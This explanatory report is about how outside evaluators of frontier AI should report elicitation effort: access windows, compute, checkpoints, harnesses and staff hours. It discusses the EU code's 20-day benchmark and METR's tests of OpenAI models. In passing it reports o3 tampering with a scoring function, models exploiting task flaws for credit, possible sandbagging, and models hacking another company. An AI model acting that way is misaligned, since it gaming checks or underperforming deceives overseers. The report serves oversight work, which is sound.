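# Reporting elicitation effort in statements that certify AI evaluation results

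## Why a test result depends on how hard the evaluator looked

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many also let outside evaluators run their own tests, often before release. Some of these evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are private organisations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed its outside evaluators as the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model has already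 proven comparably safe or the company cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

An evaluation statement is the text in which an evaluator certifies what it tested and what it found. Some evaluators publish their statements, and others share them in confidence. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff at the AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) judged the science too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. An evaluator can still certify which tests it ran, on which model, under what conditions, and with what results.

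### Why the tasks stay hidden

Much of the evidence behind a statement about dangerous capabilities never becomes public, mostly for good reasons. A test of weapons knowledge may contain detailed questions and answers on how to make weapons, and a full account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. A test set on the open internet can also end up in the training data of later models, whose high scores then mean little. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding all of this from the public and instead describing how the evaluator built and validated the test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could also be sensitive to share.

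When a developer can't publish some details of an evaluation, a trusted outsider can review them and report on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that a developer omit hazardous details from its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It also observes that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation.

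That last gap matters a great deal when the finding is "we did not see it". A reader who doubts a negative result in chemistry can look up the procedure and repeat it. A reader of an evaluation statement often has neither the questions nor the model's answers, and may not have access to the model version the evaluator used. The reader's trust therefore has to rest mostly on the evaluator's account of how it searched.

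### The terms

The models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Evaluators often test an earlier checkpoint than the one the public gets. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it gave assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers commonly train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a helpful-only model is a version without that training. Evaluators want a helpful-only model because they can mistake a refusal for an inability.

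A harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. Its effect on a test result can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that the same model never completes in a simpler harness.

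Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, compute (processing power) or further training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should draw out capability to the level that suits the test's purpose, which need not be the model's best. The network consists of AI bodies from nine countries and the EU. Under-elicitation occurs when testing fails to bring out a capability the model has. OpenAI classes avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, since the score then does not measure the capability in question.

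A null result means that the evaluator looked for a capability and did not find it. A lower bound is a result that shows the model can do at least what it did in the test, but not whether it can do more.

Evaluators can substantially underestimate a model's capabilities if they omit simple adjustments, such as writing a clearer prompt, giving the model access to a command line, or keeping the best of several answers. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the possible gains to those from multiplying training compute by between five and twenty. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which single techniques raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Two competent teams could therefore test the same checkpoint and report results that appear to come from different models.

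Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do. If an evaluator repeatedly revises its prompts on the same questions it later uses for the final score, it may fit the prompts to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to keep a separate set of questions for the final score. For statements about danger, though, missing a capability is usually the worse error.

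### One success settles more than many failures

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a simulated company network. A single success, under any prompt and with any ordinary tool, shows that it can. But if the model fails fifty times, the evaluator knows only that those attempts failed. Another attempt, with a better prompt or a larger token budget, might have succeeded.

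A METR researcher, discussing the organisation's tests of OpenAI's o1 model, argued that, in mathematical terms, elicitation by default provides existence proofs and rarely if ever completeness proofs. One working prompt is enough to show that a capability exists, but showing that it does not exist would mean covering every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to search. The researcher also noted that most claims that a model cannot do something rest on an unstated assumption that the testers tried as hard as anyone would after release. That assumption is almost certainly false, because it equates the efforts of a small team on a deadline with those of everyone who will later use the model.

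The researcher proposed giving evaluators an advantage over ordinary users, such as a model without refusal training or some room to fine-tune, but thought evaluators rarely get a substantial one. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly report that outside evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time. They argue that deeper access would reduce false negatives, or dangerous capabilities that go undetected.

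The asymmetry needs some qualification, because a success counts only if it is genuine, and models sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. In an example from OpenAI's playbook, METR estimated the longest task GPT-5.4 could complete at a set level of reliability, measured by the time a human would need. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers struck out the successes that came from such shortcuts. A single success also shows only that the model can do something, not that it can do it dependably, although a low success rate may still be worrying if attempts are cheap. But an evaluator can check a suspicious success by reading the record of the run, and has no record to check for an attempt that nobody made.

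McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard enough to bypass. The problem extends well beyond tests for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, describes a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the result as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

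### How much a null result should reassure

Null results can still be useful. Their value depends on the search's detection rate, which is the probability that the search would have found the capability if the model had it.

In an invented example, a reader thinks before any testing that there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability and 700 do not. An evaluator whose search finds the capability in 90% of the models that have it catches 270 of the 300 and misses 30. Assuming no false alarms, the 700 models without it also give null results, so 30 of the 730 null results are wrong. The chance that a model with a null result has the capability is therefore 30 in 730, or about 4%.

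A weaker search, with a detection rate of 40%, would miss 180 of the 300. It would produce 880 null results, 180 of them wrong, so the chance that the capability is present despite a null result would be about 20%. Both evaluators could truthfully write "we found no evidence of the capability".

Written generally, with p for the prior probability (the reader's estimate before the test) and d for the detection rate, this is Bayes' rule:

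P(present | null result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The prior also matters. If a developer's previous model nearly had the capability, 60% might be a fairer starting point than 30%, and the same search would then leave much more doubt about whether the new model has it.

| Detection rate | Chance left, from a 30% prior | Chance left, from a 60% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 47% |
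| 90% | 4% | 13% |
| 98% | under 1% | 3% |

Repeating a weak search helps less when both searches have the same blind spots. If their blind spots were independent, two searches with detection rates of 40% would together find the capability 64% of the time, which would bring the 30% prior down to about 13%. But a second round with the same prompts, tools and checkpoint mostly shares the blind spots of the first, so the probability would be between 13% and 20%. The detection rate d also depends on the task. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a poor score on a very easy test can be a clear sign of weakness. A model with the capability would be unlikely to fail such a test, so d is high even if the testers made little effort.

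To measure the detection rate d directly, an evaluator would need models already known to have the capability, and would have to assume that the new model hides it no better than they did. In practice, readers have to estimate d, and an account of elicitation effort is meant to help them do so. The estimate also depends on whose efforts the evaluator is trying to match. A search that would find anything a curious amateur could draw out of a model might miss a good deal that a well-funded group could. The EU code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors.

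### The five items to report

An evaluation statement should cover five things, each of which bears on the detection rate:

- Time: how long the evaluator could query the model before it lost access or had to report. A longer window leaves room to repair broken tests and run them again.
- Compute: how many tokens and attempts the model had for each task. If performance was still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI advises evaluators to present the result as a lower bound.
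- Model access: which checkpoint the evaluator tested, which safeguards were active, and whether it had a helpful-only version or permission to fine-tune.
- Tools: the harness, and what the model could use inside it, such as a web browser or a command line.
- Prompting labour: how many people spent how many hours writing and revising prompts, reading failed runs and fixing the set-up.

Existing guidance covers most of this, but unevenly. OpenAI's list of details to report includes the budget, tools, harness and elicitation methods, but not staff hours. McCaslin and colleagues include hours in their example text, which describes an invented team of six full-time researchers working over eight weeks, with another 120 person-hours from outside specialists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded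 as well as those they kept, which gives a better sense of the search than the final configuration alone.

No accepted method converts the five items into a value for d, and a lot of one may not make up for too little of another. A month with a model that refuses every relevant question could easily reveal less than a week with a helpful-only version. Vague entries are also of little use. McCaslin and colleagues, following the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, give the example of a report that mentions "custom fine-tuning" without the type of data and the method, which readers need.

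## Decide what the result is meant to show

The same amount of effort can be enough to support one claim and far too little to support another. Suppose an evaluator spends a week running two models through fifty hacking tasks, using the same simple harness and prompts for both. If the newer model solves twice as many tasks, that is good evidence that it performs better in that set-up. But the runs are weak evidence that neither model could break into a bank, because nobody tried to get the best performance out of either. An evaluator therefore needs to decide what to claim before deciding how much effort to put into elicitation.

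The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide what a result is meant to show before they build or run anything, since the purpose affects every later choice. It also recommends preregistration, in which a team reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft of its report before it starts work with the model. Deciding early also matters because a claim about what a model can do at its best may need a custom harness or special permissions, which an evaluator usually can't add after testing has ended.

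### Three kinds of claim

In its playbook of 29 May 2026, OpenAI sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds and pairs each with a choice of harness and a list of evidence to report. The playbook does not cover claims about a model's inclinations, such as the claim that it tends to deceive.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do a type of task when the set-up aims for its best credible performance | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools; elicitation guidance; effort allowed; tokens, cost and time; why the set-up is a fair proxy for the capability |
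| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another in a shared set-up | One shared harness, or a fixed set of standard ones chosen in advance; tasks, scoring and budget stay the same | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget; token efficiency or cost; known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a given kind of attack | A set-up that aims for the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The behaviour at issue; safeguards tested; elicitation strategy; harness; budget or effort |

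Strong elicitation lets the evaluator tailor the set-up to the model. OpenAI's example is compaction, which keeps relevant information in front of a model during a long task. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, so an evaluator who left it out would underestimate the model. If an evaluator compares two models, each in its own tuned harness, OpenAI wants the report to label the result a comparison of whole systems, because some of the difference may come from the harnesses.

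Evaluators who run a controlled comparison deliberately give up some performance. OpenAI accepts that a standard harness can understate what a model can do, but considers it impractical for now to build a separate one for every model and task. The International Network says that scoring should be the same for every model, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the aim, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one.

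A shared harness can also favour one side. For coding tests, OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its own open-source coding agent. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, pointed out in a February note that Codex is optimised for OpenAI's models, so using it for every model could bias a comparison towards them. The bias may be small, since METR found that GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in one of METR's general-purpose harnesses.

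An evaluator making a claim about safeguards has to specify the attacker. A test that uses only simple prompts supports a claim only about simple prompts, and a test with an unrealistically large budget can make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

One set of runs can support more than one claim. If a model breaks into a simulated network during a controlled comparison, and the success is genuine, the evaluator can also report it as a capability, but a failure would count only towards the comparison.

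### Whose effort to match

The phrase "strongest credible set-up" raises the question of who has to find it credible. OpenAI's yardstick for capability claims is a capable user. There are at least two others, and they call for very different amounts of work:

- A capable ordinary user has the public product, its usual tools and a modest budget. This yardstick suits a claim about what the released product adds to a novice's abilities.
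- A funded misuse actor can hire specialists, build a custom harness and pay for many attempts. Most claims about weapons or serious cyberattacks need this yardstick.
- The developer can train the model further, remove its safeguards and spend far more compute. This yardstick suits claims about what a model could do inside the company. It also suits models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since whoever holds the weights can retrain the model too.

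What the result is meant to show affects how much a null result should reassure readers. A search with a 90% chance of finding a capability that an ordinary user could bring out may have only a 40% chance of finding one that only a funded group could. A null result would then be much weaker evidence that the second capability is absent.

"A funded misuse actor" is still vague, so a statement should describe the actor's resources. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains one such description, written for a different purpose. Its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) describes the outside attackers against whom developers must secure their models as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

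If "several months" means three, that group puts in about 130 person-weeks. The hypothetical team in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, six researchers working for eight weeks with some outside help, puts in about 51 person-weeks. The comparison is rough, because an evaluator with a helpful-only model saves the time attackers spend getting around refusals. Still, an evaluator whose effort falls well short of its chosen actor's should say so or claim less.

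### The level the EU code requires

The code itself sets the required level of elicitation for evaluations of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Appendix 3.2 calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice, and elicitation as work that helps evaluators measure the full range of what a model can likely attain. The techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during testing, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The appendix lists some suitable methods, including fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to compute, tools and harness.

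It then sets two minimum conditions:

- The elicitation must match what the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could do.
- It must match the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example with a harness and tools equivalent to those in planned products.

The code counts a developer's own use of its model as "use", so the second condition plausibly covers internal tools as well as products for customers.

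The ten-person description does not apply to these conditions. The code leaves developers to work out who the relevant misuse actors are and what they could do. Two developers could reach quite different answers, which is another reason for a statement to state the standard it uses.

The code binds only the developers that sign it. Its drafting chairs describe it as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, in a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The same appendix covers outside evaluators indirectly, by requiring the developer to give them adequate access, resources and time (the code's example for most cases is at least 20 business days).

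Appendix 3 does not apply to the lighter checks that developers run throughout a model's life. The code's opening recitals also allow a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the risk, as a very easy test sometimes can. A statement that mentions the code should therefore make clear whether the test was part of the full risk assessment or one of the lighter checks.

The International Network's guide of July 2026 is less demanding, since it does not always call for a model's best performance. The EU belongs to the Network, and its own text conflicts with the guide less than it seems to, because the two cover different things. The guide deals with automatically graded tests in general, including tests for businesses, and leaves tests of agents and safeguards to other documents. A company that wants to know how a model will sort job applications in ordinary use has little use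 for a measure of its peak performance. Even then, the Network wants enough elicitation for the result to reflect how the model would perform in practice.

The AI Security Institute, which represents another member of the Network, says evaluators need to test dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of what models can do. An evaluator could therefore follow the Network's guide and still fall short of the EU code. Readers cannot tell from a line such as "we followed international best practice" which level the evaluator aimed for.

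### When a comparison is cited as a ceiling

METR's time-horizon measurements show what can go wrong when a reader mistakes one kind of claim for another. OpenAI's playbook presents them as an example of a set-up that is rightly fixed for comparison. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. With t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

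P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

METR first does some elicitation by trying the model on a small practice set, choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Most of its measurements use one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds copies of the model that give advice and rate possible actions before each step. METR has not optimised either harness for a particular family of models.

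This suits comparison because many of the errors are shared. If the tasks are unusually hard, every model's horizon drops. In a January note on the limits of the method, a researcher at METR (2026) reported a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher added that the error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models, and that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's exact figure.

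Suppose a company's safety report cites METR's 2025 estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, 138 minutes, and concludes that the model could not carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert eight hours. One problem with this conclusion is that the horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, so it may still succeed on longer tasks. If β were 1, the formula would give GPT-5 about a 22% chance on an eight-hour task.

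The figure also depends on the set-up. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55% to 214 minutes. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and the new estimate lay within the old confidence interval. But this is a large change for a figure that the report treated as a fixed limit.

The choice of harness is a weaker objection than it may seem. In its February note, METR compared its harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct harness in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat its Triframe harness in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

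So the company could fairly reply that METR's harnesses were not obviously limiting the models, but that would not be enough to support its conclusion. People mostly check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input. METR's researcher thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could improve results moderately. A group planning an attack could also build a harness for that one job, and none of these tests tried to imitate that.

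The range of tasks also limits what the result can show. METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and its researchers found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by sight. METR also warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks let the test measure longer horizons, but a 50% horizon is still not an upper limit on what the model can do.

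The company could have used the figures to compare models. In the January set-up, METR estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 for OpenAI's earlier o3, although the error bars overlap. A claim about risk requires more evidence than a measurement like this. When METR assessed GPT-5 for catastrophic risk, it also used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

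A comparison can support a safety claim if someone has already tested the reference model hard enough. The EU code lets a developer treat a new model as similarly safe if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks, and if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. But any capability that testers missed in the reference model may go unnoticed in the new one as well. And if the harness suits the reference model better, the new model can appear no more capable even when it is more capable.

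## State how long the evaluator had the model

A report of "two weeks of access" tells readers roughly how long the evaluator could query the model, but not how much testing it did. In that time, a full team might have spent ten days on the version later released to the public, or one person might have spent two days on an older version. Evaluators can express the length of an access window (the time they have with a model) in at least six ways, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more.

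### Six ways to count

In an invented example, a company gives an outside evaluator access to a new model from Monday 2 to Friday 13 March 2026 and wants the report by the end of Tuesday 17 March. The evaluator has three staff working full-time on the test. For the first three days, they have only an earlier checkpoint. On Thursday 5 March, the company supplies the final checkpoint, which it intends to release, but its servers fail on Monday 9 and Tuesday 10 March.

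| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Every day from the first day of access to the last, including both | 12 |
| Working days | Calendar days minus weekends and public holidays | 10 |
| Usable days | Working days on which the model ran well enough to test | 8 |
| Days on the final checkpoint | Usable days with the last version the evaluator received | 5 |
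| Person-days | Days multiplied by the number of full-time staff | 15 on the final checkpoint |
| Analysis days | Working days between the end of access and the deadline | 2 |

The evaluator could truthfully claim either "12 days of access" or "five days with the final model". Multiplying the 12 calendar days by the number of staff gives 36 person-days, more than twice the 15 it had with the final model. Those 15 person-days equal three working weeks for one person. The hypothetical team in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard works about 17 times as many person-days.

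To judge a null result, a reader mostly needs to know how many days the evaluator had with the final checkpoint and how many person-days it spent. Person-days limit how many failed runs the staff can read and how many prompts they can revise. But some work takes time however many people are available, such as restarting a two-day run after it exposes a fault. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that one METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. At five days a week, that is about 15 person-days, the same as three people working for five days. One person with three weeks can wait for slow runs and rethink the approach, whereas three people with five days can cover more tasks at once but have less time to learn from the results.

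Calendar days matter mainly for automated tests, which can run over a weekend. An evaluator can give the dates and let readers work out the calendar and working days. Dates also prevent a common counting error. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that collects published figures, miclchen counts METR's work on OpenAI's o1-preview from 3 to 9 September 2024 as six days, which leaves out one end date, but counts SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 as eight, which includes both.

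Usable days are harder to define, because access can be poor without failing completely. When METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models, it had trouble giving one of them a larger token budget because the interface was unreliable. A statement should mention such problems even if the evaluator didn't lose a whole day to them.

Analysis days matter because the scores are hard to interpret until someone has read the runs. In the example, the staff might discover on 16 March that a broken tool caused half of the failures. They could report the fault but not fix the tool and rerun the tests, because their access ended on 13 March. If the company had wanted the report on the last day of access, the analysis would have taken time away from testing.

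The access window is sometimes almost irrelevant. Anyone can download the weights of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so METR could in principle have tested them for as long as it liked. It instead reported spending roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones. By contrast, in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked another company. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved during those six days.

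For the invented evaluation, a few sentences are enough to give readers all six quantities:

> Three full-time staff had access from 2 to 13 March 2026. They tested an earlier checkpoint on 2–4 March and the final checkpoint on 5, 6 and 11–13 March (15 person-days). The model was unavailable on 9 and 10 March. The staff had two more working days for analysis after access ended.

### Fifteen days or three weeks

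METR tested o3 and o4-mini before OpenAI released them in April 2025, and the two organisations gave different lengths for the work. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR gave the time as "only three weeks" in its own report, as quoted in a post by miclchen. Miclchen compiled the post with help from an AI model and asks readers to check the originals, but The Decoder also described METR's work as a three-week evaluation before release.

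Both figures could be accurate. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI counted working days and METR counted weeks, since three working weeks contain exactly 15 working days. But "spanned" fits calendar days at least as well, and OpenAI did not specify which it meant. Fifteen consecutive calendar days contain only 10 or 11 working days. In that case, METR's three weeks might include preparation before the models arrived, or analysis and writing after the tests ended. A reader who has only the system card therefore can't tell whether METR had about 10 working days or 15.

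Dates would have settled this. METR also described its later evaluation of GPT-5 as taking three weeks, but in that case miclchen's post gives the dates. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. That is 23 calendar days, or 17 working days, counting both end dates, so "three weeks" rounds down slightly.

The system card for o3 and o4-mini also omits how the 15 days were split between the two models and how many METR staff worked on the evaluation. OpenAI wrote that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints", although outside assessors also had the final launch candidates. METR may have spent few or none of the 15 days on the versions released to the public.

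TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the evaluation in "a relatively short time" and only with "simple agent scaffolds", or harnesses. METR expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher performance.

That caveat affects some of METR's findings more than others. METR put the 50% time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Given its remarks about effort, both figures are better read as lower bounds. METR also found that o3 had tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs of one task, and more testing time would not have undone that finding. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but this null result is weaker because the evaluation was short and because, as OpenAI's summary acknowledges, sandbagging would not necessarily be visible in the outputs.

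Other testers of o3 apparently had less time than METR. TechBriefly (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's release plans left less than a week for testing. If both accounts are right, a single figure for "external testing" of o3 would have been misleading, and a developer that summarises several evaluations should give the time for each one.

### The 20-business-day benchmark

Two documents suggest that an adequate evaluation takes at least 20 business days. Both include qualifiers that summaries tend to omit.

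Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the code must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". In their January paper on outside access to models, Charnock and colleagues overstate this at one point by writing that the code requires this period for most evaluations. A developer could justify a shorter period for a quick and familiar test, and might have to allow a longer one for a new method.

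The 20 days also cover more than testing. Design and analysis count towards them, and the appendix does not require the developer to keep the model available throughout or to keep supplying the same checkpoint. In the invented example, the evaluator had 10 working days of access and 2 for analysis. If it had also spent the 8 working days before 2 March preparing its tasks, it could claim 20 business days in total and would still have had only 5 with the final checkpoint. (The code mentions 20 business days in another place too, as an example of how long a developer might keep open a public call for evaluators. That is time spent looking for a tester, and none of it counts as testing.)

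The second document is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a collaborative network of independent evaluation organisations, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version to 4 December 2025. According to the wording in miclchen's post, at least 20 business days "are often necessary" to carry out the stages of evaluating "substantially novel systems".

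So AEF-1 applies its figure to fewer cases than the EU code does, but makes a stronger claim about them. If 20 days are often necessary for a novel system, a shorter evaluation will often be inadequate. The code calls 20 days appropriate for most risks and methods, which leaves open whether 15 would be enough. A statement of compliance with "the 20-day standard" should name the document and specify which days the evaluator counted. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini fell short of 20 business days on either reading of "15 days", although OpenAI released the models before either document existed.

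The code gives no data to support the number, and 20 days may be too few. TechBriefly's sources said that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, and that the testers found concerning capabilities only after two months. That is about 40 working days, twice the benchmark. This evidence is thin because it comes second-hand from unnamed people and doesn't show how intensively the testers worked. They were also testing an unfamiliar kind of model with few ready-made tests. Still, it is a reason not to assume that 20 days of testing will find everything important.

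### What one to three weeks allows

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators who have one to three weeks before release can usually try basic prompts and attacks, run public benchmarks and reuse existing tools. This is often enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of how capable the model is. But evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a harness for the task at hand, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues warn that elicitation can be shallow as a result. METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, and its remark about simple harnesses fits this description well.

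A short window does the most harm when a finding depends on steps that must happen in sequence. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, the staff need to read the record, work out whether the model or the harness caused the failure, change something and try again. An evaluator with five days may have time to do this only once or twice. A short window affects a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge much less, because most of the test can run in an afternoon.

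Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of staff, so a longer window also means more expert hours. But an evaluator can add people, which helps with work that divides easily, such as reading hundreds of separate runs. It can also prepare in advance. An evaluator that has already tested the developer's previous model with the same tasks may learn more in one week than a newcomer learns in three. A statement should therefore mention how much of the test material existed before access began, especially if the window was short.

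Automation complicates the count further. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has defended its shorter testing periods partly by citing efficiency gains from automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can certainly shorten the time needed to run tests, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the time needed to check the results. During the six days at OpenAI's offices, METR and Redwood Research had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe those agents as often unreliable. If AI agents read most of the runs, the evaluator should report this next to the person-days, along with how many of the agents' judgements a person checked.

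### The case against longer windows

Charnock and colleagues give three reasons for developers to keep access windows short. Long evaluations may delay a release, and they take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to oversee them. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's version no longer resembles the released one.

Evaluations do take staff time, but developers can reduce the amount. The same paper suggests appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators and following common standards, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation over terms.

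The best way to address the worry about delay is to start testing earlier. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, drawing on work by the evaluator Apollo Research, point out that developers can let outsiders query checkpoints during training, through the same kind of interface used for released models. Four weeks of testing then doesn't have to add four weeks to the schedule. But this makes the third problem worse, because more of the testing is done on versions that will change.

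How much that matters depends on how much the checkpoints differ, which is disputed. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test intermediate checkpoints instead of the final model, while OpenAI said they were nearly identical to it. If OpenAI is right, results from an early checkpoint should mostly carry over, so changes to the model are a poor reason to shorten the testing window. If the former employee is right, evaluators need more time with the final version. Neither view supports giving an evaluator nothing more than a few days with an early checkpoint.

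A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint, such as building the harness, repairing broken tasks and trying out prompts, and save some days to rerun the important tests on the final one. In the invented example, five days with the final checkpoint would be considerably more useful if the staff had spent 2–4 March on this early work rather than waiting for accounts and permissions. Some of the early work may still be wasted, since prompts that suited the earlier checkpoint may not suit the final one. A statement should say what the staff did with each checkpoint as well as how long they had it.

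Charnock, Williams and colleagues would go further and have evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Their proposal is mainly about how companies manage the risks of using AI internally, but it would also change what evaluators report about time. An evaluator with permanent access has no access window to state, so readers would need the dates and person-days for each checkpoint it tested.

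## State the compute spent and whether more would have helped

The access window limits what an evaluator's staff can do, and the evaluator also limits what the model can do on each attempt, mainly by capping its tokens. Test-time compute is the processing a model does while working on a task, as opposed to during training, and recent models can use a great deal of it to improve their results. If a statement omits the cap, readers can't tell whether the model was unable to do the task or ran out of tokens. Much of the evidence on the effect of test-time compute comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

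### The figures to report

- Reasoning setting: many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 solved 41% of a set of puzzles at the low setting and 53% at medium. At high, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would turn 82% into about 30%, so a statement should also say how many attempts ended without an answer.
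- Token budget per attempt: agents reread much of the same text at every step, so the total depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts repeated (cached) input. A statement should say which tokens count.
- Number of attempts: how many times the model tried each task, and whether the score is the average or the best. The evaluator should add whether the model could resubmit answers within an attempt, and whether it learned if they were right.
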